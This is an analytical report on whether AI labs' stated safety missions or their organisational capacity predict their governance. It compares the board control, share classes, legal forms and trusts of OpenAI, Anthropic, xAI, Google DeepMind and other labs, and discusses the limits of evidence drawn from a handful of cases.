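# Do stated safety commitments or organisational capacity predict how AI labs govern themselves?

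## How AI labs are governed

An AI lab is an organisation that develops advanced general-purpose AI models. It may be a company, a nonprofit or a division of a larger firm. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, while Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. The labs sell similar products, hire from the same pool of researchers and buy from the same few chipmakers, but they differ considerably in who has authority over them. For example, a nonprofit foundation picks OpenAI's board, while one founder of Meta can outvote all its other shareholders.

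A lab's governance choices are its decisions about who holds authority over it and under what rules. One explanation for why these choices differ between labs is stated commitments, meaning public declarations of a safety aim or promise, such as a mission statement or a charter. On this view, founders who say they worry about dangerous AI go on to build stronger checks on themselves. A rival explanation is organisational capacity, or what a lab is able to do. Founders whom investors are eager to fund can insist on terms that founders with less bargaining power could not get, and a rich lab can staff a review committee that a small start-up cannot.

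Whether stated commitments or organisational capacity predict governance matters mostly to people outside the labs, who can read a mission statement but can rarely observe a board meeting. If stated commitments predict governance, the mission statement is useful evidence about what outsiders cannot see. If they don't, a legislator or a prospective employee would do better to ask who holds the votes and who supplies the money and computing power. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that the worst harms from AI would fall on people who own no part of the company, and that regulators may struggle to prevent those harms because they know less than the firms do and because developers can move abroad. The public therefore has a large stake in how labs restrain themselves. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also worry that an unusual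 corporate structure could lead regulators to oversee a lab less than they should.

Nobody appears to have tested the question directly across labs, and there are too few large labs for a statistical test to be very informative. Most of the evidence comes from comparing cases, which can disprove a general claim more easily than it can establish a cause.

### Boards and their duties

A board of directors is the small group with final authority over a corporation. It approves the largest decisions and hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. But a board can be unable to enforce a decision it has the formal right to make. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week. Microsoft had offered him a job in the meantime, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein note that many of OpenAI's top researchers would probably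 have followed him there.

The board chooses the chief executive, so it matters who chooses the board. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and can vote them out. But a company's charter, the founding document it files with a state government, can give particular groups the right to fill certain seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), lists the seven seats on Anthropic's board as they stood shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Holders of common shares filled two seats. Investors with voting preferred shares, which typically put their owners ahead of common shareholders in a payout, filled one. A trust had the right to fill the other four and had left one vacant.

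Most large US companies now put every director up for election each year. On a staggered board, only about a third of the seats are up for election each year, so a hostile shareholder has to win two elections to get a majority. Anthropic will switch to staggered three-year terms once most of its co-founders have left, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's share prospectus.

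Directors must use this authority in line with their fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the company and its shareholders. A director who steered a contract to a firm she secretly owned would breach it. The duty's implications for safety are less clear. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that under the law of Delaware, the state where most large US companies incorporate, shareholders' financial returns should prevail when profit and safety conflict. But they qualify this heavily, because under the business judgment rule courts generally decline to second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith. A board that held back a model for three months of extra testing could argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and a court would very probably accept that. Executives' pay, the share price and the prospect of losing the next board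 election likely push boards towards profit more strongly than the law does.

### Separating votes from money

A share usually gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote on company matters. A company can separate the two by creating classes of shares with different voting and economic rights. Anthropic's public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Its strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim on profits but almost no voting rights (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

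A supervoting share carries more voting power than its economic stake. Commonly, each founder's share has ten votes and each public share has one. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, the founder has 100 votes and everyone else together has 90, so the founder gets about 53% of the votes with a tenth of the shares. Anthropic went further and created a single share, held jointly by its seven co-founders, that has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

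Founders find it much easier to arrange this control before they sell shares to the public than afterwards. Buyers who dislike the terms of a new listing can stay away, but existing shareholders who are about to lose influence can sue. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a Legal 500 newsletter for deal lawyers, gives the contrasting example of the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders tried to add such control seven years late and ended up in a Delaware court. Shareholders have similarly challenged a change in Meta's share structure that would preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. Bargaining strength, the ability of founders or managers to get the terms they want from investors, staff and partners, therefore depends partly on when they bargain.

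### Four ways to set up a lab

The default structure for an AI lab is the ordinary for-profit corporation. Shareholders elect its directors, who owe their duty to the company and its shareholders. Meta and Alphabet both have this structure, and Alphabet's board has final authority over Google DeepMind.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors have to balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A duty to balance these interests is weaker than a duty to put the public first, and the general public cannot enforce it in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company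 is listed on a national exchange, they can instead qualify with $2 million worth of shares, where that is less than 2%. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, based on The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2% would have cost roughly $22 billion. Listing therefore made it possible for a few well-off individuals to bring such a lawsuit. They would still need a reason to bring a case that could reduce the profit from their own shares, and judges tend to defer to boards.

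For these reasons, McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a company can profess a public purpose as a pretext and that the public benefit corporation (PBC) rules will hardly constrain it. They seem right that the rules do little to compel a company to pursue its stated purpose. The form does give some protection to directors who already want to spend money on safety, because it makes it harder for an investor to argue that the spending was improper. A company can also give up the status. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI developers' safety practices.

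A nonprofit parent changes who controls a lab, not just the lab's stated purpose. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to private owners. Its directors typically choose their own successors, and state attorneys general supervise whether it keeps to its charitable purpose. Because a nonprofit cannot sell shares, it is much harder for it to raise the billions of dollars that training models costs. One solution is for the nonprofit to control a company that can sell shares. Investors buy into the company and share in its profits, while the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. OpenAI has this structure. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation still controls the business, which is now called OpenAI Group PBC.

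Foundations own large businesses in parts of Europe, above all in Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein summarise the research on these firms as mixed but fairly positive. Most studies find that they do about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. Fewer studies examine whether they also treat society better, but those findings tend to be positive too. It is hard to know how far this research applies to AI labs, which repeatedly need huge sums from outside investors. Even with secure funding, a board that picks its own successors could turn out to be incompetent or drift from its mission, and no shareholder could vote it out.

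An appointing trust is a lighter device. It has no economic ownership of the business but holds a special share, used mainly to elect directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), for example, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described arrangements to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

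The strength of any of these devices depends partly on who can change the rules. A right to appoint the board, for example, is weaker if somebody else can take it away. Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs its trust, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trustees.

### Three layers of governance choice

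The governance of an AI lab involves three distinct layers of choice. The lab's legal form determines whose interests the directors must consider, while its voting and appointment rules determine who the directors are. Oversight bodies and safety frameworks deal with particular decisions, such as whether to release a new model.

An oversight body is a board committee, trust or outside panel whose job is to review or constrain management's decisions. The usual kind is a board committee, in which a few directors handle a subject for the whole board. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the company's prospectus were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, oversees the company and can halt a model's release. The layers can overlap,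 as with Anthropic's trust, which is an oversight body that works through an appointment rule.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and describes how the lab will test for them and what safeguards it will put in place if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is an early example. Shareholders do not normally vote on such a policy, so a lab can adopt or rewrite one much faster than it can rewrite its charter.

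This report separates the layers because they place different demands on founders. PBC status doesn't change the founders' voting power, while letting outsiders pick most of the board could one day lead to the founders losing their jobs. A safety framework mainly requires administrative capability, meaning the staff, money and procedures to run the tests and reviews, at least until it conflicts with a product launch. A lab might give up a lot at one layer and little at another, and a single verdict on whether its governance is "strong" would hide that difference.

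The voting rules that shield Anthropic from investor pressure have also relaxed an ordinary check on its managers. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies, and The Standard reported that it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is also the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

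### Who can replace the board

The table below describes the main labs as of late November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public offering had closed, which puts its new share structure into effect. Under this structure, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the co-founders hold a majority of the votes for the other three. OpenAI remains private and has no plans to list before 2027, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. That listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Future of Life Institute lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies.

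| Lab | Legal form | Who can replace the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats; the co-founders, through their majority vote, for the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold supervoting shares |
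| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, through supervoting shares |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed for-profit corporation | Elon Musk, through his voting power at SpaceX |

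## What would show that ideals or capacity predict governance

A fair test needs measures of ideals and capacity that an observer can take before looking at the governance they might explain. For example, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Anthropic's co-founders have all kept a great deal of voting power, but only Anthropic's co-founders also let an outside trust fill most of the board. Explaining this difference by saying that they cared more about safety is circular if the trust is also the main evidence that they cared.

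### Measuring ideals and capacity

The simplest measure of a stated commitment is whether the founders made one before they settled the lab's structure, and whether outsiders could check it. For example, outsiders could see a lab break a promise to hold back any model that fails a named test, but "We will develop AI responsibly" rules out almost nothing. Mission statements in founding documents are weaker evidence than they look, because the law often requires them. A Delaware public benefit corporation must name a public benefit in its charter and a charity must state a charitable purpose, so founders who choose either form will have a declared mission whatever their reasons for choosing it.

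In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that the power of B over A equals A's dependence on B, an idea Jaquette explains in the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*. A's dependence grows with how much A wants what B controls, and shrinks as it becomes easier for A to get it elsewhere. The founders' advantage over an investor is therefore the investor's dependence on them minus their dependence on the investor. A founder with offers from ten funds depends little on any one of them. So a reasonable measure of the founders' bargaining strength is how many serious investors were competing before the parties agreed terms, together with how much the lab would lose if its founders left. The share of votes the founders ended up with would be a bad measure, because it is the result of the bargaining.

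Capital dependence is how far a lab's survival or progress depends on money or computing power supplied by outsiders. Resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out in *The External Control of Organizations*, explains organisations' behaviour by who controls the resources they need. Jaquette lists three factors that determine dependence in the theory: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and how few alternatives there are. For an AI lab, one could ask how many months it could keep training models without a given cloud company, whether that company can refuse to serve it or attach conditions, and how long switching to another supplier would take. The size of the bill alone does not measure dependence, because a resource can be a very small part of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation cannot function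 without it, as Nienhüser (2008) notes in *Resource Dependence Theory*, a review of the evidence.

Long contracts complicate the measurement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Such agreements make it less likely that one supplier's refusal could stop the lab. They also commit the lab to payments it can make only if it keeps earning or raising a great deal of money.

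An observer could measure administrative capability by counting the people whose main job is to test models for dangerous abilities or review releases, and by finding out their budget. Counting committees would be circular, because committees are part of the governance that administrative capability might explain.

### The argument from ideals

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, study companies that raise money from investors and then let "guardians", people whom the investors did not choose, sacrifice profit for a mission. OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees are guardians, and the only earlier company with guardians that Fried and Reiter know of is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. They argue that a firm with guardians reflects the beliefs that it should be run partly for society's benefit, that directors appointed by investors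 cannot be trusted to do that, and that guardians who answer to nobody else can represent society.

An argument that ideals predict governance can build on these beliefs, but it also has to say why founders would act on them. It needs three premises:

1. The founders think that investor control would lead to unsafe decisions.
2. They are free to choose a different structure.
3. They are willing to accept what it costs.

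There is fairly good evidence that some founders distrusted investor control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic to doubts about whether the profit motive could keep AI's risks in check. TIME reported that Anthropic's co-founders reasoned in 2021 that very powerful AI would need new governance structures to benefit the public. They disregarded venture capitalists' usual advice to innovate on the product but not on the structure of the business. Founders have an incentive to present their past decisions well to journalists, so documents from the time would be stronger evidence.

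Companies differ in how freely they chose their governance. According to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose their guardians deliberately, whereas OpenAI has guardians because it began as a nonprofit, and regulators in Delaware and California make them hard to remove. OpenAI's present structure is therefore little evidence of what its present leaders would choose, though the decision to found a nonprofit could still reflect its founders' ideals. A test has to compare each governance choice with what the people who made it had said by that time.

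Ben & Jerry's shows how guardians can cost a company's owner money. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the firm in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that the firm's Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Boycotts followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then let the licensee sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. One case also can't show how often guardians fail, but it gives investors a reason to resist guardians or demand a better price for accepting them.

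Anthropic's founders may have accepted only part of that cost. As of May 2026, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of stockholders dismiss the trustees. The provision is hard to interpret without knowing who asked for it. The founders might have conceded it to investors, which would suggest they had limited bargaining power. They might also have wanted protection against foolish trustees, which is compatible with caring a lot about safety.

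If the three premises hold, the founders should accept constraints that bind themselves too, because founders usually own a lot of stock and stand to gain from a fast launch. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that "superstakeholders", people with a large stake in a start-up's future profits, including employees paid in shares, can push a company towards profit even when ordinary shareholders are weak. Founders who take this danger seriously ought to let somebody else overrule or remove them. But a founder who distrusts only investors could keep all the power, as could one who sincerely believes that she is the safest person to be in charge, and the resulting structure would look the same as one designed for personal power. The prediction therefore tests only ideals that include some distrust of oneself.

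The constraints should also last as a lab grows. A start-up with no product gives up little when it promises to put safety before revenue. The promise becomes harder to keep when an investor offers several billion dollars on condition that the company drop it, or when a competitor is about to release a better model. *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, argues that Anthropic's stronger focus on its mission has reduced its strategic flexibility. If a lab keeps a constraint through several such moments, ideals become a more plausible explanation. But a constraint can also last because a regulator won't let the lab remove it, so we would also need to know whether the lab tried to.

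### Three arguments from capacity

Capacity covers several different things, and they don't all push governance in the same direction.

Bargaining strength predicts that founders will get the terms they want, but not which terms those will be. If investors were equally desperate to fund two founders, one could ask for and get ten votes per share, while the other could ask for and get a trust with the power to dismiss her. Their labs would then have very different boards. Bargaining strength would explain why both labs departed from ordinary terms, but explaining the difference between them would also require an account of the founders' aims. A cynic could say that nearly everyone wants power, in which case founders in a strong position should nearly always choose to control the company themselves. Founders who could have done so but made themselves removable would be evidence against that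 view.

Capital dependence predicts a move towards the terms that investors ordinarily get. In resource dependence theory, those who control a resource can influence the organisations that need it without owning them or giving them orders. Pfeffer and Salancik argued, in passages that Nienhüser quotes, that outsiders exert much of this influence through the choice of top managers, because powerful suppliers favour executives who will protect their interests. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 fits this account well, because Microsoft and the staff controlled resources that OpenAI could not do without. But the staff were as important as the money, so it is not a clean example of capital dependence.

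The theory also directly challenges the argument from ideals. Pfeffer and Salancik held that circumstances usually affect what an organisation does more than any individual's preferences. They cited studies in which a change of leader explained little of the variation in organisations' results compared with differences in their surroundings. The studies covered leaders who took over existing organisations. The founders of a new lab can write its charter, so their preferences might matter more, at least at first.

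Nienhüser judges the theory well confirmed overall but identifies a gap. Pfeffer and Salancik say that a dependent organisation can respond to pressure by complying, hiding information, finding other suppliers or trying to gain influence over the supplier, but they don't say systematically when it will do which. A lab that gives in to an investor and a lab that resists could therefore both seem to confirm the theory after the fact. *More than a Metaphor* (2013) addresses a related complaint, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Testing the theory requires a prediction made in advance. For instance, labs that need a large sum soon and have few possible funders should move towards ordinary investor terms, while labs with ample cash or many suppliers should move less.

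Even a lab whose investors have few votes could drift towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's account of how this happens in listed companies. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company's shares because it plans to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs may therefore have the company pollute before any bidder appears. Supervoting shares can prevent such a takeover, but they don't remove the pressure from partners who supply computing power or employees who hold stock. Changes in voting rights therefore only partly measure how far a lab has moved towards its funders' interests.

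If administrative capability shapes governance, labs with more of it should have more committees and more detailed procedures. A firm with thousands of employees has more to coordinate than a firm with fifty, and it can afford specialists to write and apply the rules, even if its founders care no more about safety. Administrative capability doesn't obviously affect who elects the board, because a trust that appoints directors can operate with a handful of people. If large labs had longer safety frameworks but were no more likely to let outsiders remove their founders, administrative capability would explain the frameworks but little else about how the labs govern themselves.

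### Formal rules and actual control

A long safety framework might have little effect on the lab that publishes it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt formal structures because the people around them expect it. Having the right departments and policies makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract money and survive, whether or not they improve its work. Following the rules to the letter can get in the way of the work, so organisations leave a gap between the formal rules and what people do, and avoid inspecting it closely. Meyer and Rowan call this gap decoupling, and their examples include hospitals that try to ignore information on their cure rates.

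Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its practice, to be most common where outsiders find it hard to judge results, as with schools. AI safety seems similar. A customer can tell whether a model writes good code but not whether the lab's tests would have caught a rare and dangerous ability. Labs would then probably publish similar-looking frameworks but differ a lot in what they do. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, and thought people inside such organisations often work hard and in good faith to make things run. A gap between a lab's rules and its practice therefore doesn't prove that its founders were insincere.

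Their theory also suggests which governance choices are most informative. They claimed that organisations lose considerable legitimacy when they innovate in important structural ways. If so, a lab that sets up an unfamiliar trust has probably accepted a real loss of legitimacy, while a lab that publishes a framework after its competitors have done so may just be meeting expectations. However, different audiences expect different things, so a strange structure may worry a bank but reassure a safety researcher whom the lab wants to hire.

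Telling real authority from apparent authority requires evidence about decisions. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes visible governance structures from an organisation's ability to control its AI systems, and gives advisory committees with no veto as an example of a symbolic structure. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how common symbolic structures are. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more practical standard. Under it, a lab that claims somebody can halt a model should give that person's name, the date the arrangement took effect and a number that outsiders can measure. The lab should also show that somebody has used the power or tested it under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. They think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, since a good reviewer may get a plan changed long before anyone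 has to stop it.

### How ideals and capacity can work together

An unusual governance structure may require both founders who want it and investors who can't refuse it. The table below shows what would happen if both were necessary.

| What the founders want | Weak bargaining strength | Strong bargaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who can check them | Ordinary investor terms | A trust or nonprofit that can overrule them |
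| Personal control | Ordinary investor terms | Supervoting shares |

Ideals make no difference to the result among weak founders, so a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that ideals are irrelevant. Looking only at strong founders would suggest that ideals explain everything. The best-known labs have all obtained billions of dollars, so most of their founders or managers probably had considerable bargaining strength at some point. A comparison limited to these labs will therefore tend to overstate the importance of ideals across the whole industry and understate the importance of bargaining strength.

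Ideals can also increase bargaining strength. If talented researchers prefer to work for a lab with a safety mission, the lab can hire them more easily, and investors have to compete harder to fund it. In that case, bargaining strength is one of the ways ideals affect governance, rather than a rival explanation. Capital dependence may weaken this advantage over time. Founders who could dictate terms for their first $100 million may have much less choice when they need $50 billion, because few investors can supply that much.

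### Why a handful of labs can't settle it

With only a few labs, chance can produce what looks like strong support for ideals. In an invented example, four of eight labs declare a safety mission. Three of the eight have a special structure, and all three have a mission. There are 56 ways to choose three labs out of eight, and in 4 of them all three have a mission. If the special structures were assigned at random, the probability of this pattern would therefore be 4/56, or about 0.07.

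Researchers often want this figure to be below 0.05 before they take a pattern seriously. It could not have been that low here, because no arrangement of these labs would favour ideals more. If one of the three special structures had belonged to a lab without a mission, chance would produce a pattern at least that favourable half the time (28 of 56 arrangements). An analyst's judgement about whether one vague mission statement counts could therefore decide the outcome. And if the four labs with a mission also had the most sought-after founders, the same data would support bargaining strength as a predictor equally well.

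The calculation assumes that each lab made its choice independently, but real labs did not. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, and Google owns DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic. Suppose two of the three invented labs with special structures shared founders, and we count them as one. That leaves seven labs, three of which have a mission and two of which have a special structure. The probability that both labs with a special structure also have a mission by chance is 3/21, or about 0.14. Labs can also copy each other even when they share no people. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in the same field often become alike as each tries to deal sensibly with uncertainty.

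Adding smaller companies would help only a little, because few of them have special legal forms. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris counted 4 with such forms among 96 US start-ups.

The evidence itself has problems that better statistics would not fix. Leaders sometimes write a commitment to justify a structure they have already chosen, in which case the structure explains the commitment. Many important documents are also private. For example, Fried and Reiter could not find the full terms of Anthropic's kill switch. Even a published agreement shows only the final terms. To measure bargaining strength properly, researchers would want to compare those terms with each side's first draft and see who conceded.

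A direct cross-lab test is still missing, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. The study used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. The wide spread suggests that companies can make the same promise and behave very differently. But a secretive company could keep its promises and still score badly, and the study doesn't test what caused the differences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly scores the frameworks of twelve companies, and a future test could try to explain those scores. Fan and Nguyen compare the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in detail, but three labs are too few to separate the effects of ideals and capacity.

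A careful comparison of cases is probably the best method available. The political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett describe a method called structured, focused comparison, in which a researcher asks the same questions about every case and ignores whatever doesn't bear on them. This makes it harder to emphasise ideals in one case and money in another just because each makes a better story. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the method to six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software to labs' voluntary commitments. Rost asked six questions about each and was the only person to rate the answers, using a four-point scale. Rost acknowledges that six cases can reveal patterns but can't establish causes. Some requirements came under more strain where the AI was more capable, but those cases may also have had weaker institutions for unrelated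 reasons.

For AI labs, the useful questions are these:

- What had the founders said about safety before they chose the structure?
- Who else would have funded them, and on what terms?
- Who can remove the founders or overrule them?
- What happened the first time a constraint got in the way of money or a product launch?

It also helps to compare a lab with its own past. Suppose a lab's leaders and mission stay the same for five years, its need for money grows a hundredfold, and it then drops a constraint that its new investors objected to. Its growing need for money can explain that decision better than a mission that hasn't changed, though one would still have to check whether the law or the competition had also changed. Suppose instead that several investors offered to fund the lab without any constraint, and its founders still chose trustees who could remove them. Bargaining strength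 would explain why the founders had a choice, and their ideals would be the most natural explanation for what they chose.

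## Stated mission and choice of legal form

Google DeepMind is good evidence that a safety mission isn't sufficient for a lab to adopt an unusual legal form, since it has such a mission and a conventional form. Whether a safety mission is necessary depends on what counts as one. xAI has had an unusual legal form, but it is hard to decide whether its mission is a safety mission.

### How rare the unusual forms are

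Most AI start-ups are ordinary corporations. Idris found that only 4 of 96 US-incorporated start-ups in The Information's Generative AI Database had a special legal form (nonprofit or benefit corporation). The count dates from late December 2023 at the earliest, since Idris's article mentions xAI's unusual structure, which The Information reported on 26 December 2023. A news site compiled the database, so it is not a random sample. The count also leaves out labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, and labs incorporated abroad, such as Mistral and DeepSeek. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably account for three of the four. If so, only one of the other 93 start-ups had such a form.

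Unusual forms may be no rarer in AI than elsewhere. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* cites a study by Michael Dorff and colleagues that found 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital firms made about 50,000 investments in the same period, so the PBC share was around 1.4%. The comparison is rough because one figure counts companies and the other counts investments. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a law-firm article, calls xAI's form "far from unusual for an AI startup" and part of a growing trend, but it supports this with Anthropic and OpenAI, and looking only at the most famous labs gives that impression.

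The count doesn't show how many of the 96 start-ups had declared a safety mission. If 20 had, at least 16 of them still chose to be ordinary corporations.

Founders have a practical reason to do so. Andrew Harper, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Information that these structures create friction with investors and that most start-ups don't want the extra complexity. Weiss explains that a venture capital firm meets dozens of companies for each one it funds and expects to see standard documents. In 2022, about 85% of start-up charters followed a single industry template. A founder whose paperwork needs special attention may lose the investor to another company. The friction is probably small for a PBC, which is nearly an ordinary corporation. It is larger for a limited liability company, the form OpenAI's business used until 2025, because that form can cause tax problems for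 people who invest through venture funds. Sam Altman said in May 2025 that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025).

Very sought-after founders can ignore much of this. Anthropic's first announced funding round raised $124 million when the median for that stage was $11 million, and Weiss argues that investors will overlook even radical departures from normal terms to fund such a company. This supports the view that bargaining strength explains which founders can adopt an unusual form. But the investors who led Anthropic's early rounds were known for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI, so the founders' ideals may have been one source of their bargaining strength.

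### One lab with several missions

According to the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company and turned it into a benefit corporation the following month. Accounts of its mission at that time differ. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces the company to Musk's belief that the big technology firms put profit ahead of safety. On its website, xAI described its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe". Its charter committed it to creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole".

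The charter is the least informative of these, though it seems the most official. Its wording closely follows Nevada law's definition of a general public benefit, so any company that took the form could have used it. If the website states the real mission, xAI took an unusual legal form without having a safety mission, which means that such a mission isn't necessary for taking one. If Musk's own explanation counts, xAI fits the argument from ideals. The insurance company Lemonade is a clearer case from outside AI labs. It went public as a PBC, so founders can choose the form for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

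xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* notes that Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. In the same month, xAI announced a funding round of $6 billion. Pressure from investors would explain the timing, but so would a wish to escape the duties that came with the status, and the dates alone can't settle it. The stated mission is a poor explanation for the change, because xAI kept its scientific mission after it dropped the legal form.

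### Labs that wanted independence, and labs that didn't ask

DeepMind's leaders wanted an unusual legal form but could not get it. Google bought the lab in 2014, and DeepMind's managers later spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that their proposals included a structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind remained part of a for-profit company. DeepMind's leaders had fairly strong views about governance, but they had already sold the company, so the decision was Google's and their main remaining leverage was the threat to leave.

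A lab can keep its legal form while losing the people that form was meant to govern, as Inflection did. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with two partners to build a personal AI assistant, and organised it as a PBC. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In early 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff and licensed the company's technology. Weiss calls such deals, in which the licence fees go towards repaying the start-up's investors, quasi-acquisitions. Inflection's directors still had a public benefit duty, but it didn't apply to the researchers' work at Microsoft.

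Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has a safety aim in its name. According to its website, the company's business model protects its research and safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Weiss thinks this may hint at a special governance structure. It may also just mean that the company has patient investors and no product yet, which could be true of an ordinary corporation too. Without its charter and investor agreements, Safe Superintelligence cannot be counted as a case for or against the argument from ideals.

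Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ordinary for-profit companies with no well-known safety mission. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, built its reputation on releasing models that others can download and modify. DeepSeek, founded in China the same year, says its goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, but this goal includes no promise about safety. Alibaba Cloud belongs to a larger group, so its managers could not have chosen its legal form alone. Z.ai and Mistral relied on outside investors.

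DeepSeek is the most informative of these. Its early money came from a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded, so he had little need to please venture capitalists. He still set up an ordinary company. Evidently, founders who don't depend on outside investors won't choose a special legal form unless they want one. The comparison with American labs is imperfect, because company law differs between countries and not all of them have an equivalent of the PBC.

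### Conviction or advertising

Founders might adopt a special form mainly to impress recruits, customers and regulators. Weiss lists several explanations scholars have offered for why PBCs are relatively popular among technology firms, including that these firms compete for younger customers and employees, and that they hope to avoid new laws by appearing to regulate themselves. In a post for ECGI, a European institute for research on corporate governance, Weiss suggests that the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic may be better understood as "PR instruments". If so, a safety mission and an unusual form would often appear together because both are advertising, and neither would do much to predict how a lab will act when safety becomes expensive.

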